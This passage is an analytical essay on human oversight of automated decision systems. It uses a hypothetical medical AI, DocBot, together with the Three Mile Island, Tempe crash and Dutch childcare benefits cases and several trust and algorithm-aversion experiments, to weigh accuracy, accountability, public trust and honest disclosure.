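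Responsibility is harder to automate. DocBot cannot lose a medical licence, pay damages or resign. This shows that some person or organisation must answer for each decision, not that a person must make it. A hospital could let DocBot decide routine cases if patients could quickly reach a doctor with the power to reopen them and a named manager answered for the whole system. The case for involving a person in each decision is strongest where a mistake would be grave, an appeal might come too late and the right answer depends on a judgment about someone's life that no rule fully captures. Sentencing meets these conditions, but most decisions about hospital appointments do not.

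### Roles for justification, dignity and accountability

An organisation that wants these benefits has to decide what the person is there to do, which Crootof and colleagues say lawmakers rarely make clear. They describe nine roles, two of which, correcting errors and taking over when a system fails, serve accuracy, fairness and safety. A person may also be there to slow a system down, to help users deal with it, to keep a job or to show that someone has done something about the risks. The other three roles are to justify decisions, to protect the dignity of the people affected and to be accountable for the outcome.

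A person in a justificatory role gives reasons for the decision. She needs to understand how the system reached it but does not need the power to change it. A doctor who does not know why DocBot refused an operation can only make up a plausible reason, and the patient may then dispute something that had no bearing on the refusal.

An overseer in a dignitary role is meant to prevent the organisation from treating someone, such as a patient, as an object. The strong version of the argument requires only that the overseer be human. The weak version, which is more plausible, also requires that she have enough time to learn about the case and, if the patient is to have a real hearing, enough power to act on what she learns.

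In an accountability role, a person answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues say she can legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is a doctor who receives recommendations from software and remains free to reject them.

A doctor who understands DocBot's refusals can explain them to patients. If she cannot change them, though, the hospital should not describe a meeting with her as an appeal or hold her responsible for the result. Similarly, a vehicle licensing clerk who can only repeat that the computer will not allow something has no real power over the decision, even though he receives the complaints.

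Some organisations may want a person only to take the blame when something goes wrong. Researchers call such a person a "liability sponge". Her employer does not have to give her time, information or authority, because she only has to be present.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such people can take the blame after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed, bought or managed the system. This can happen without anyone planning it, because news reports tend to focus on whoever was at the controls.

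One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

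Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found deep problems in how the plant was run and recommended better control room design, but also said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But she argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers who gave them misleading instruments, and from managers who kept the reactor running although they had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble.

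Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, it is fair to blame an overseer only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island had the power because they could turn the pumps on and off, but their instruments misled them about what the reactor needed. It would be unfair to blame them for acting on that information, unless they had good reason to doubt it.

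The operator in the Tempe crash is less sympathetic, because she was streaming a video when she should have been watching the road. The monotony of the job may reduce her blame but does not remove it. By 2019, when Elish's article appeared, the operator faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter.

Blaming her does not clear Uber. Sterz and colleagues allow two parties to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions. Uber controlled the car's braking and the staffing and supervision of its test drives, so it had more ways than she did to prevent the crash, and more time to use them.

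Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of moral responsibility as a model for law. The law can be harsher on operators than that account. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold the person in the loop liable for accidents with robots, even when someone more remote might have been better placed to prevent them.

An overseer can also be to blame for accepting conditions that she knows make her job impossible. A doctor with six minutes to review each plan may not be to blame for missing a subtle error, but she may be to blame for never telling the hospital that six minutes is too short. How much we can expect of her depends on whether she could complain without losing her job.

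### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. In 2013, the tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, drawing largely on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament. The model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review.

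The official received no information about why an application had scored highly, so she could not explain the score to the parent or tell whether it reflected a suspicious figure in the application or the parent's nationality. The tax authorities stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, so parents were already losing money while she looked at their file.

She could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error, and the authorities could then demand back tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for them to reclaim everything a family had received and stop all future payments. The rules left little or no room to adapt these measures to a family's situation.

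The authorities also automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking for either, if a supposed fraudster had to repay more than 3,000 euros or had received more than 10,000 euros in a year. Anyone labelled this way lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, a single parent with two children and a full-time job at the minimum wage could receive more than 3,000 euros in a month. A demand to repay two months' benefits would therefore be enough to label that parent a deliberate or grossly negligent fraudster.

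Officials asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money, but consistently refused to say what was missing or which information they thought was false. Parents had no useful way to answer. Some lost their homes, and those in charge took years to admit how serious the problem was.

A human took part in this process, and it still failed on every value described above. More information about the scores would probably have helped, since an official who saw that a parent had received points for not being Dutch could have discounted those points or objected. But some officials might have done neither. Staff also searched for possible fraudsters by nationality without using the model. After a warning about 120 to 150 people, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who were Ghanaian nationals.

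Reviewing individual files also gave officials no control over the model. The model adjusted its scoring as it learned from past cases, "with no meaningful human oversight", according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

Amnesty International, which campaigns against this kind of profiling, claimed that asking about Dutch citizenship made nationality a risk factor. The Dutch government disputed this, but its defence is weak because the answer affected people's scores. Amnesty does not blame the model for the whole scandal, much of which came from harsh laws and how officials applied them. Taking back a year's benefits over a signature would have been unreasonable even if the scores had been fairer.

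Parents were the first to suffer from these failures. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble, but the public did not learn of the scandal until 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money.

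The resignation was a real form of accountability, but it was collective and came about eight years after the model was introduced. Amnesty International cites a newspaper report from January 2021 that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. It also cites an article by the Dutch journalist Jesse Frederik whose title translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators".

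The officials who reviewed the files do not seem to have become a moral crumple zone, since most of the public blame fell on the government. How much blame each official deserved depends on what she knew and could do. She could not fairly be blamed for missing that nationality affected a score nobody had explained to her. But if she called a mother a fraudster over a missing signature, she could see how trivial the error was, and she was responsible for the label to the extent that she had a choice. Her superiors had made that choice harder because they had to show that fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave the authorities a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusations were true.

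### What a fair hearing takes

The person who hears a case needs enough time to read the file, listen and check what she hears. The hearing should also come before the decision takes effect, unless waiting would be dangerous. Dutch parents had to prove their entitlement after their payments had stopped, when every week of delay made them poorer.

The overseer needs the system's actual reasons, in enough detail to tell the affected person what counted against them and what evidence might change the result. A parent who is told only "your application scored highly" has nothing to respond to, but if she is told "your contract has no signature", she can send a signed copy the same day. If nobody can get such reasons out of a system, an organisation should not use it for decisions that people have a right to contest.

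Discretion means that she can depart from the usual rule when it does not fit the case, for example by asking for the missing signature instead of reclaiming the money. She should record her reasons so that others can check that she makes the same allowance for everyone in the same position. She also needs the authority to make exceptions, because she cannot help the person in front of her if a manager or the software routinely reverses them.

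The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* describes answerability as the affected person's ability to reach a human who can review and change an automated outcome, and to have their challenge matter. For the organisation, this means naming who answers for the individual decision and who answers for the system. A doctor can answer for how she treated one patient, but the managers who bought DocBot and set her workload must answer for those choices.

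Having to explain her decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also backfire. If she must file a report only when she overrides the system, agreeing with it is easier, and she may let a bad decision stand because she doubts she could defend changing it. Her employer can reduce this pressure by also asking her to justify a sample of the decisions she left unchanged.

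## Public trust: what people believe when a human is in charge

A hearing can help the patient who attends it, but most people decide whether to trust a hospital before they meet anyone who works there. They may know only that DocBot writes the treatment plans and that a doctor reviews them. Knowing this can change what they believe about the hospital, even if the doctor never changes a plan.

### Trust, trustworthiness and uptake

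Trust is a belief or attitude. *Ties of Trust* (Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common definition: the attitude that someone or something will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. A system is trustworthy if you would be right to have that attitude towards it. Uptake is whether you use the system.

Suppose a patient knows that DocBot gets 90 per cent of plans right and believes that a doctor corrects half of the wrong ones without spoiling any. She expects 95 per cent of the reviewed plans to be right, 5 points more than DocBot achieves alone. But if the hospital employs the less careful doctor described earlier, who spoils more plans than she corrects, only 88.5 per cent will be right, which is 1.5 points lower than without a doctor.

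People often use systems they distrust, so uptake can differ from trust too. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers about employers that use AI in hiring. On a five-point scale, their intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8 per cent doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. So an employer with plenty of applicants can't assume that they accept how it chooses among them.

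People may also trust an AI diagnostic tool partly because they trust the health system that uses it, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes. Similarly, patients may trust BetterTogether because they trust doctors in general, although they know nothing about how well its doctors review DocBot's plans.

### Why a doctor's presence is reassuring

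In-Mind gives several reasons why people might trust an AI system more when a human is involved. The most obvious is that they expect the human to catch mistakes. They also tend to assume that humans are better at tasks involving personal contact or subjective judgment, at showing empathy, and at considering individual circumstances. A patient with an unusual medical history may worry that DocBot will treat her like the average patient, and hope that a doctor will take her history into account.

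Some people believe a human is easier to talk to and might be persuaded to change a decision. They may also expect the doctor to explain DocBot's diagnosis if they ask, and to take responsibility if it is wrong.

Finally, a human can make a new technology feel familiar. In-Mind compares this to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a smartphone. The picture makes the transaction look like an ordinary card payment, though it plays no part in moving the money.

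Most of these reasons assume that the doctor understands DocBot's plans or has some power over them. But she can make DocBot feel familiar without either, and a photograph of her on the hospital's website might be just as effective.

Patients may eventually care less about having a doctor involved, because chatbots are becoming more human-like and people are getting used to them. The attitudes measured in trust experiments could therefore change within a few years.

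### Telling people that a human is involved

According to Laux, an experiment by Aoki (2021) suggests that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. This first impression may not last through months of good or bad experience with the system.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, describe the finding more narrowly. People trusted a combination of human and AI more if they were assured that humans would keep the power to decide. This is a stronger promise than saying a human is involved somewhere.

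Reis and colleagues' own experiments tested a weaker promise, that a doctor was working with AI. Participants all read the same answers to four patients' questions, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot or a doctor working with AI. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

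In the first experiment, participants rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the AI's (by 0.28 standard deviations) and more reliable than advice from a doctor with AI (by 0.29). Ratings of the AI's advice and the doctor-with-AI advice did not differ detectably. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern, which appeared again in the second experiment. Participants in that experiment were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had played any part in it.

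So the doctor's involvement did not restore the trust people lost when they heard about the AI. In-Mind cites this study as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but the study's results do not show that.

ChatGPT had produced all the answers, and a doctor had checked and edited them, so only the label "doctor with AI" was accurate. Participants trusted the same answers more when the label hid the AI's role in writing them.

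Differences in trust were not matched by differences in uptake here either. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. In the doctor group, 19.3 per cent saved it, compared with 18.5 per cent in the AI group and 22.9 per cent in the doctor-with-AI group. Neither AI group differed from the doctor group by more than chance could explain. This is a weak test of uptake, because saving a link takes one click and doesn't commit anyone to following medical advice.

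The result may differ from Aoki's because people had different ideas of what the human would do. An assurance that humans keep the final decision tells people that a human is in charge, whereas a doctor who revises a chatbot's answers might only skim them. Reis and colleagues suggest that this framing could be crucial but did not compare the two descriptions directly.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how labels affect people's judgment of faulty arguments, reports an average trust rating of 3.69 for commenters labelled as human and 2.93 for those labelled as AI. The "Human+AI" condition scored 3.39, while "AI+Human" scored 3.06, only slightly above AI alone. People may therefore care whether the human or the AI seems to be leading.

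People can trust a doctor less when they know she uses AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. People rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.66 when it said she used AI for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. They were also less willing to book an appointment if the doctor used AI for any of these purposes.

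These differences are fairly small, but they show that the effect of combining doctors with AI on trust depends on which one was there first. BetterTogether might look more trustworthy than the fully automated AutoMedica, yet less trustworthy than a hospital that does not mention AI at all. A hospital that already has doctors should therefore not expect to gain trust by announcing that they will now supervise DocBot.

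*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, found that people considered advice more credible if it came from a nurse than from AI, but this effect was modest compared with the effect of the advice seeming intuitive. A patient who judges advice this way may reject a correct but surprising diagnosis and accept a wrong one that sounds familiar, regardless of who signed it.

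There is also some evidence that people trust the same output more when they are told that humans have checked it. Paraschou and colleagues found this effect when they showed participants ChatGPT's analysis of Greek political speeches and told some of them that people had validated part of it. However, the study had only 29 participants, most of them students.

### What people will trade for human involvement

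Conjoint experiments test how much people value human involvement when they must give up something else for it. Advice ratings don't show this, because people give up nothing when they rate advice. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two systems that differ in several ways. The researchers vary each feature at random, so they can estimate how much it changes the chance that someone chooses a system.

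Wang and colleagues gave each job seeker eight such choices between hiring systems. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system, averaged over all the other features.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
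| The share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected falls from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified applicants. But the choices were hypothetical and left out the drawbacks of human review. A real employer might take weeks longer to reply if someone had to read every application. The participants came from an online panel, so they may not represent job seekers in general.

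Surveys suggest that people remain reluctant about AI even when humans are involved. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI even to help with those decisions. In a 2025 Pew survey, American workers were more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace.

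British people seemed to care much less about human involvement in a similar experiment on public services. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Participants chose between systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. The systems differed in how much of the decision the algorithm made (25 to 100 per cent), how often its decisions were correct (80 to 99 per cent), cost, transparency and whether applicants could appeal.

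For visas, people preferred the systems with the most human involvement. They had the same preference for parking permits when officials had little discretion over who received one. But human involvement had a small effect compared with accuracy and cost. It also did little to make up for a system's other faults, although in one of the parking tasks people minded high costs less when a human did most of the work.

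The result changed when officials had a lot of discretion and gave out parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities. People then preferred to limit the human's share of the decision to 25 per cent. This is surprising, because people usually assume humans are better at tasks like judging someone's needs. They may have feared that officials would be inconsistent or favour people they knew.

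Horvath said in the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* that citizens "want working technology" and will give up heavy human supervision to get it. The job seekers' choices fit this less well, even though both experiments varied accuracy by about 20 points. Perhaps people want a human more when the decision is about their own career than when it is about a stranger's visa. "A human decides" is also easier to picture than an official who makes 75 per cent of a decision. The experiments were also more than six years apart, so attitudes may have changed.

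The kind of service matters in other studies too. In *Artificial intelligence in public services*, Gesk and Leyer report that 329 participants preferred AI to humans for general public services but preferred humans for specific ones.

The answer also depends on who is asked. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes an experiment in which 987 Americans considered whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The public servant would take eight weeks, while the AI would be faster but wrongly reject more people. On average, participants accepted a 2.4-point loss of accuracy for each week saved.

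Welfare claimants were more reluctant to use the AI than non-claimants, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Only a fifth of the sample were claimants, so an overall average would mostly reflect the views of people the system would never assess. An agency has to ask its claimants directly to find out whether they trust a system.

### Apparent and actual involvement

Participants in these experiments could weigh human involvement against a stated accuracy rate. Patients and job applicants may see only that someone has signed a letter. They rarely know how often a real system is wrong, let alone how many of its mistakes a human corrects.

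*Strange Loops* (2019), by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, distinguishes apparent from actual human involvement in automated decisions. The two often match. Patients at BetterTogether believe that a doctor reviews DocBot's plans, and they are right if she reads the plans and can change them. AutoMedica appears to have no human involvement and has none.

But actual and apparent human involvement can also occur separately. Nominal oversight is apparent but not actual involvement, as when BetterTogether's doctor signs every plan without reading it. If AutoMedica advertises a fully automated service but its staff quietly correct the plans, humans are involved without patients knowing. Patients may then distrust a plan that somebody has checked carefully.

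People base their trust on how involved a human appears to be, because that is what they can see. A patient receives the same signed plan whether the doctor studied it for 20 minutes or approved it in two seconds. The signature may reassure her before she has any evidence that the review achieved anything. Signing plans takes a doctor almost no time, whereas reviewing them properly takes hours.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is further evidence that people do not value a human only for correcting mistakes. If they did, human involvement should matter more to them when mistakes are common. Yet it raised the chance of choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 per cent and 23.9 points at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent may depend on the statistical method, but there was no sign of a rise.

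The job seekers also slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. This preference stayed about the same as wrongful rejections became more common. It should have grown, because only the first human can accept an applicant the AI would reject.

One explanation is that job seekers want a person to consider them as individuals, whether or not this changes the result. Another is that a high error rate made them doubt the human as well as the AI. The job seekers were not asked why they made their choices.

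Overseers may see a system very differently from the public. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants checked a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Some corrected the position of the boxes it drew around the objects, while others only marked its answers as right or wrong. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, although its accuracy was the same.

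The effect did not appear in two further experiments, in which participants adjusted the words a system used to identify a text's topic. This task is partly a matter of opinion, so a correction may have felt less like fixing an error. People in the photograph experiment also thought the system was getting worse over time, while those in the text experiments thought it was getting better, although accuracy did not change in any of the experiments.

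These participants were users rather than trained overseers, but a similar effect could occur in a hospital. A doctor who spends her day correcting DocBot may come to trust it less, while her patients trust it more because she is there. To give patients an accurate picture, the hospital could start by telling them about the errors she has found.

### Giving people good reasons to trust

A hospital's statement that a doctor reviews every plan is poor evidence that the review works, because a hospital with nominal oversight can say the same. Suppose all hospitals claim to review plans properly, but only half do. A patient who reads her hospital's claim should still think there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is true.

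Now suppose an outside inspector tests the reviews, and 90 per cent of hospitals with a proper review pass, compared with 20 per cent of those with nominal oversight. Among 100 hospitals, split evenly between the two kinds, 45 with a proper review and 10 without one would pass. A patient who learns that her hospital passed should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that its review is proper to 45 out of 55, or about 82 per cent. If hospitals could mark their own tests and nearly all of them passed, she would learn almost nothing from a pass.

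Warranted trust therefore needs an overseer who is independent of the organisation that benefits from the system. The doctor who reviews plans can still work for the hospital, but someone else has to check her work, and that person should choose which cases to inspect and have a job that does not depend on keeping DocBot in use. Laux goes further, arguing that institutions should build in distrust of their overseers so that the public has good reason to trust them.

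*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tended to prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. It took place in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment was about how to regulate AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence of what people want from a hospital or an employer.

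However, the checks that give people the best reasons for trust may not reassure them most. An independent audit for bias affected the job seekers' choices only about a quarter as much as having a human decide. One reason may be that an audit gives applicants no one to talk to. A hospital may have to explain its audit findings to patients before the audits increase their trust much.

The hospital should also publish data on how well its oversight works. The data could include how many plans each doctor reviews in a day, how many wrong plans doctors catch in tests, how many correct plans they change for the worse, how many patients appeal, and how often those appeals succeed. The share of plans that doctors override is not enough on its own, because careful reviewers of a good system approve nearly everything, just as careless reviewers do.

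Most patients will never read such a record, but journalists, patients' groups and other doctors can, and patients can rely on the judgment of those they trust. The hospital can protect patients' privacy by publishing totals instead of individual cases, as long as the independent overseer can check the totals against the files.

Finally, an organisation has to disclose its failures as well as find them. An incident at OpenAI involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after finding out.

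These dates do not show whether the delay was justified, since a company may need time to establish what happened. But until 10 September, the government could not respond to a problem that OpenAI already knew about. Oversight can help a company find and fix a problem while the people affected continue to trust a system that has already failed.

Organisations have a reason to delay disclosing a failure, because disclosure may reduce trust in them. One risk is algorithm aversion, which a hospital can reduce by reporting how often its doctors make the same kind of mistake without DocBot. But if the failure shows that DocBot is less reliable than patients believed, their trust should fall.

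Prompt disclosure also makes it more informative when a hospital reports nothing. If patients know that the hospital reports serious failures within days, and that an outsider would notice if it didn't, a month without a report gives them some evidence that nothing serious has gone wrong.

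## Where the four goals conflict

A doctor's review can make patients more willing to accept DocBot's plans while making the plans less accurate. Whether patients gain overall depends on how many would otherwise refuse DocBot and how good their treatment would be without it.

### When reassurance is worth some accuracy

Suppose DocBot alone gets 90 per cent of plans right, doctors without DocBot get 80 per cent right, and DocBot with a doctor's review gets 87 per cent right. Half of patients would accept DocBot's plans without review, and 80 per cent would accept them with a doctor's review. Patients who refuse get a plan from a doctor who does not use DocBot.

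If u is the share of patients who accept DocBot's plans, x is the accuracy of those plans and h is the accuracy of doctors without DocBot, the accuracy for all patients is:

ux + (1 − u)h

| Arrangement | Patients who accept | Accuracy of the plans they get | Accuracy for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocBot alone | 50% | 90% | 85.0% |
| A doctor reviews every plan | 80% | 87% | 85.6% |
| Patients choose whether to have a review | 80% | 90% unreviewed, 87% reviewed | 87.1% |
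| A doctor signs every plan unread | 80% | 90% | 88.0% |

Reviewing every plan gives slightly more patients a right plan than using DocBot alone, even though the doctor introduces more errors than she removes. Out of every 100 patients, 50 would have accepted DocBot anyway, and their chance of a right plan falls by three points. Another 30 accept only because of the review, and their chance rises by seven points. The review helps overall only if its accuracy is above h + (u₀/u₁)(a − h), where a is DocBot's accuracy, h is the accuracy of the care patients get if they decline DocBot, and u₀ and u₁ are the shares who accept without and with a review. The threshold here is 86.25 per cent, so a slightly less accurate doctor would cancel the benefit.

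The result is just as sensitive to the other figures. If more than 56 per cent of patients would accept DocBot unreviewed, the hospital does better without the review. It also does better without the review if doctors working without DocBot are nearly as accurate as DocBot, because patients who refuse DocBot then lose little. Where people cannot refuse a system, as welfare claimants often cannot, a review that lowers accuracy cannot make up for it by raising uptake.

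Letting patients choose works better than imposing either arrangement on everyone. The 50 who are happy with DocBot avoid the doctor's mistakes, and the 30 who want a review get one. This assumes that offering a choice does not change how patients feel about DocBot, but it might.

### The doctor who changes nothing

The most accurate arrangement in the table is also the dishonest one. Patients accept DocBot because they think a doctor has checked its plans, but she does not read them and so never makes them worse by changing them.

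The 30 patients who accept only because of her signature wanted a plan that a doctor had checked. The hospital gives them one that no doctor has checked and hides this from them. More of them get the right plan, but the hospital has made a decision that was theirs to make. Some may also have wanted a doctor for reasons the accuracy figure doesn't measure, such as having someone notice that they were frightened of the treatment.

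A signature from someone who had not read the output would also increase the use of a bad system. If DocBot were right only 75 per cent of the time, raising its uptake from 50 to 80 per cent would lower accuracy across all patients from 77.5 to 76 per cent. Patients could not tell that the system was bad, because the signature would look the same.

The benefit also lasts only while the secret is kept. Suppose a newspaper reveals that nobody reads the plans, and only 30 per cent of patients then accept them. Accuracy for all patients falls to 83 per cent, two points lower than if the hospital had never claimed to review anything. A year and a half of this distrust would cancel the gain from one year of deception. Patients at other hospitals might stop trusting real reviews. A hospital with this secret also has a reason to keep auditors away, which makes it less likely to discover DocBot's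 errors.

### How little control people ask for

Doctors, as well as patients, can refuse to use an algorithm. Experiments suggest that a small amount of control makes people much more willing to use one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict the percentiles (ranks out of 100) of 20 American high school students in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, but 76 per cent did when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

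A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model. When they could not adjust it, 47 per cent chose to use it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71 per cent by 5 and 68 per cent by 2. People wanted some control but seemed not to care how much. In both experiments, those who could adjust the model also made better predictions, because more of them used it.

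One possible reason is that people want a forecast to feel like their own. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research by Fildes and colleagues, which found that forecasters make some small adjustments to take ownership of a forecast. Adjustments made for that reason are unlikely to improve accuracy, so they are safer if they are small.

A third experiment, with 818 people, supports this. Participants made ten predictions, learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who adjusted the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used them unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust them freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. People who chose different methods may have differed in skill, but participants offered limited adjustment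 also did better than those offered unlimited adjustment.

Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often made the model's predictions worse, but think this may be worthwhile if it gets people to use the model. Participants knew when they chose the model that they could adjust its predictions by at most two percentiles, so they were not deceived, unlike people who rely on the signature of an overseer who hasn't read what they signed.

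But a tight limit prevents large corrections. A doctor who could change DocBot's doses by only 2 per cent would do little damage, but she could not stop a fatal dose. She also could not make full use of information DocBot lacked, and Dietvorst and colleagues say large adjustments may improve accuracy in such cases. So this way of reconciling accuracy with uptake may sacrifice safety.

Later studies support the main finding to varying degrees. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict demand for rental bicycles. They too were more willing to use a model they could adjust. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Of the 68 people who made better predictions than the model, 67 had seen its predictions, so some people can improve on an algorithm's output. Cheng and Chouldechova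 (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly confirmed the original result and reported problems in reproducing it.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland the same task of predicting maths results. Participants chose between the model's estimates and another person's, knowing both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not change the estimates. When they could, they chose it about 73 per cent of the time, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

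Participants also adjusted the worst estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. They saw only the information the model had used, so they may have been unable to recognise an unusual student.

This experiment could show the drawback of human control but not its main benefit, because the alternative to the model was equally accurate and getting more people to use the model could not improve their predictions. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the alternative was people's own much worse judgment, so higher uptake made up for the errors people added. A hospital should therefore find out how good its patients' alternative is before it accepts a less accurate review to increase uptake.

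None of these participants were patients, and they were deciding how to earn a bonus. The results are better evidence of whether doctors would use DocBot than of whether the public would accept it.

### Caution and consistency

Safety may require a doctor to stop a plan that is probably right, because missing a danger is much worse than stopping a plan needlessly. Suppose 200 of DocBot's plans each have a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Stopping them all would block about four dangerous plans and 196 safe ones. If the doctor replaced the safe plans with her own and was right 80 per cent of the time, about 39 patients would get a wrong plan.

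She can avoid most of these errors by holding each plan for a second look instead of replacing it. The 196 patients might wait an hour and then receive DocBot's plan after all, so they would mainly lose time. This does not work when a car is about to hit someone, because the only choices are to brake now or not.

Rules for overseers can mishandle the conflict between accuracy and safety. According to Laux, the European Parliament proposed in 2023 that overseers should not interfere with an AI system if doing so would increase risks or harm its performance. Taken literally, this would forbid overseers from stopping a system as a precaution if that made it less accurate overall, even if it saved lives.

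Respect for individual circumstances can conflict with treating people alike. Suppose DocBot postpones knee operations for patients who smoke. One doctor makes an exception for anyone who cares for a disabled relative, but her colleague never does. Both doctors listen carefully to their patients, yet two carers with equally bad knees get different treatment because different doctors were on duty when they came.

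The hospital could have doctors record their exceptions, decide which ones are justified and apply those to everyone. Carers would then get the same answer from both doctors. The doctors would have less discretion as the list of exceptions grew, though they would still need some for patients in circumstances nobody had considered.

### Trust, vigilance and blame

People who believe that someone else is checking a system may check it less themselves. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms. Suppose a hospital doctor catches 60 per cent of DocBot's dangerous doses and a nurse catches half of those the doctor misses, so 20 per cent reach patients. If each checks less carefully because of the other, and the doctor catches 30 per cent and the nurse 20 per cent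 of the rest, 56 per cent reach patients. An attentive doctor working alone would let through only 40 per cent.

Patients may also stop taking their own precautions. A hospital that wants patients to stay alert has to tell them what the doctor checks and what she might miss, even though this makes the review less reassuring.

Disclosing a failure involves a similar trade-off over time. Suppose the hospital discovers that reviewed plans are right for only 60 per cent of patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of all patients, and for 90 per cent of the rest. The average is still 87 per cent, and if 80 per cent of both groups accept DocBot, accuracy for all patients is 85.6 per cent, as before. If the hospital announces only that it has found "a problem with DocBot", and uptake falls to 50 per cent in both groups, accuracy for all patients drops to 83.5 per cent.

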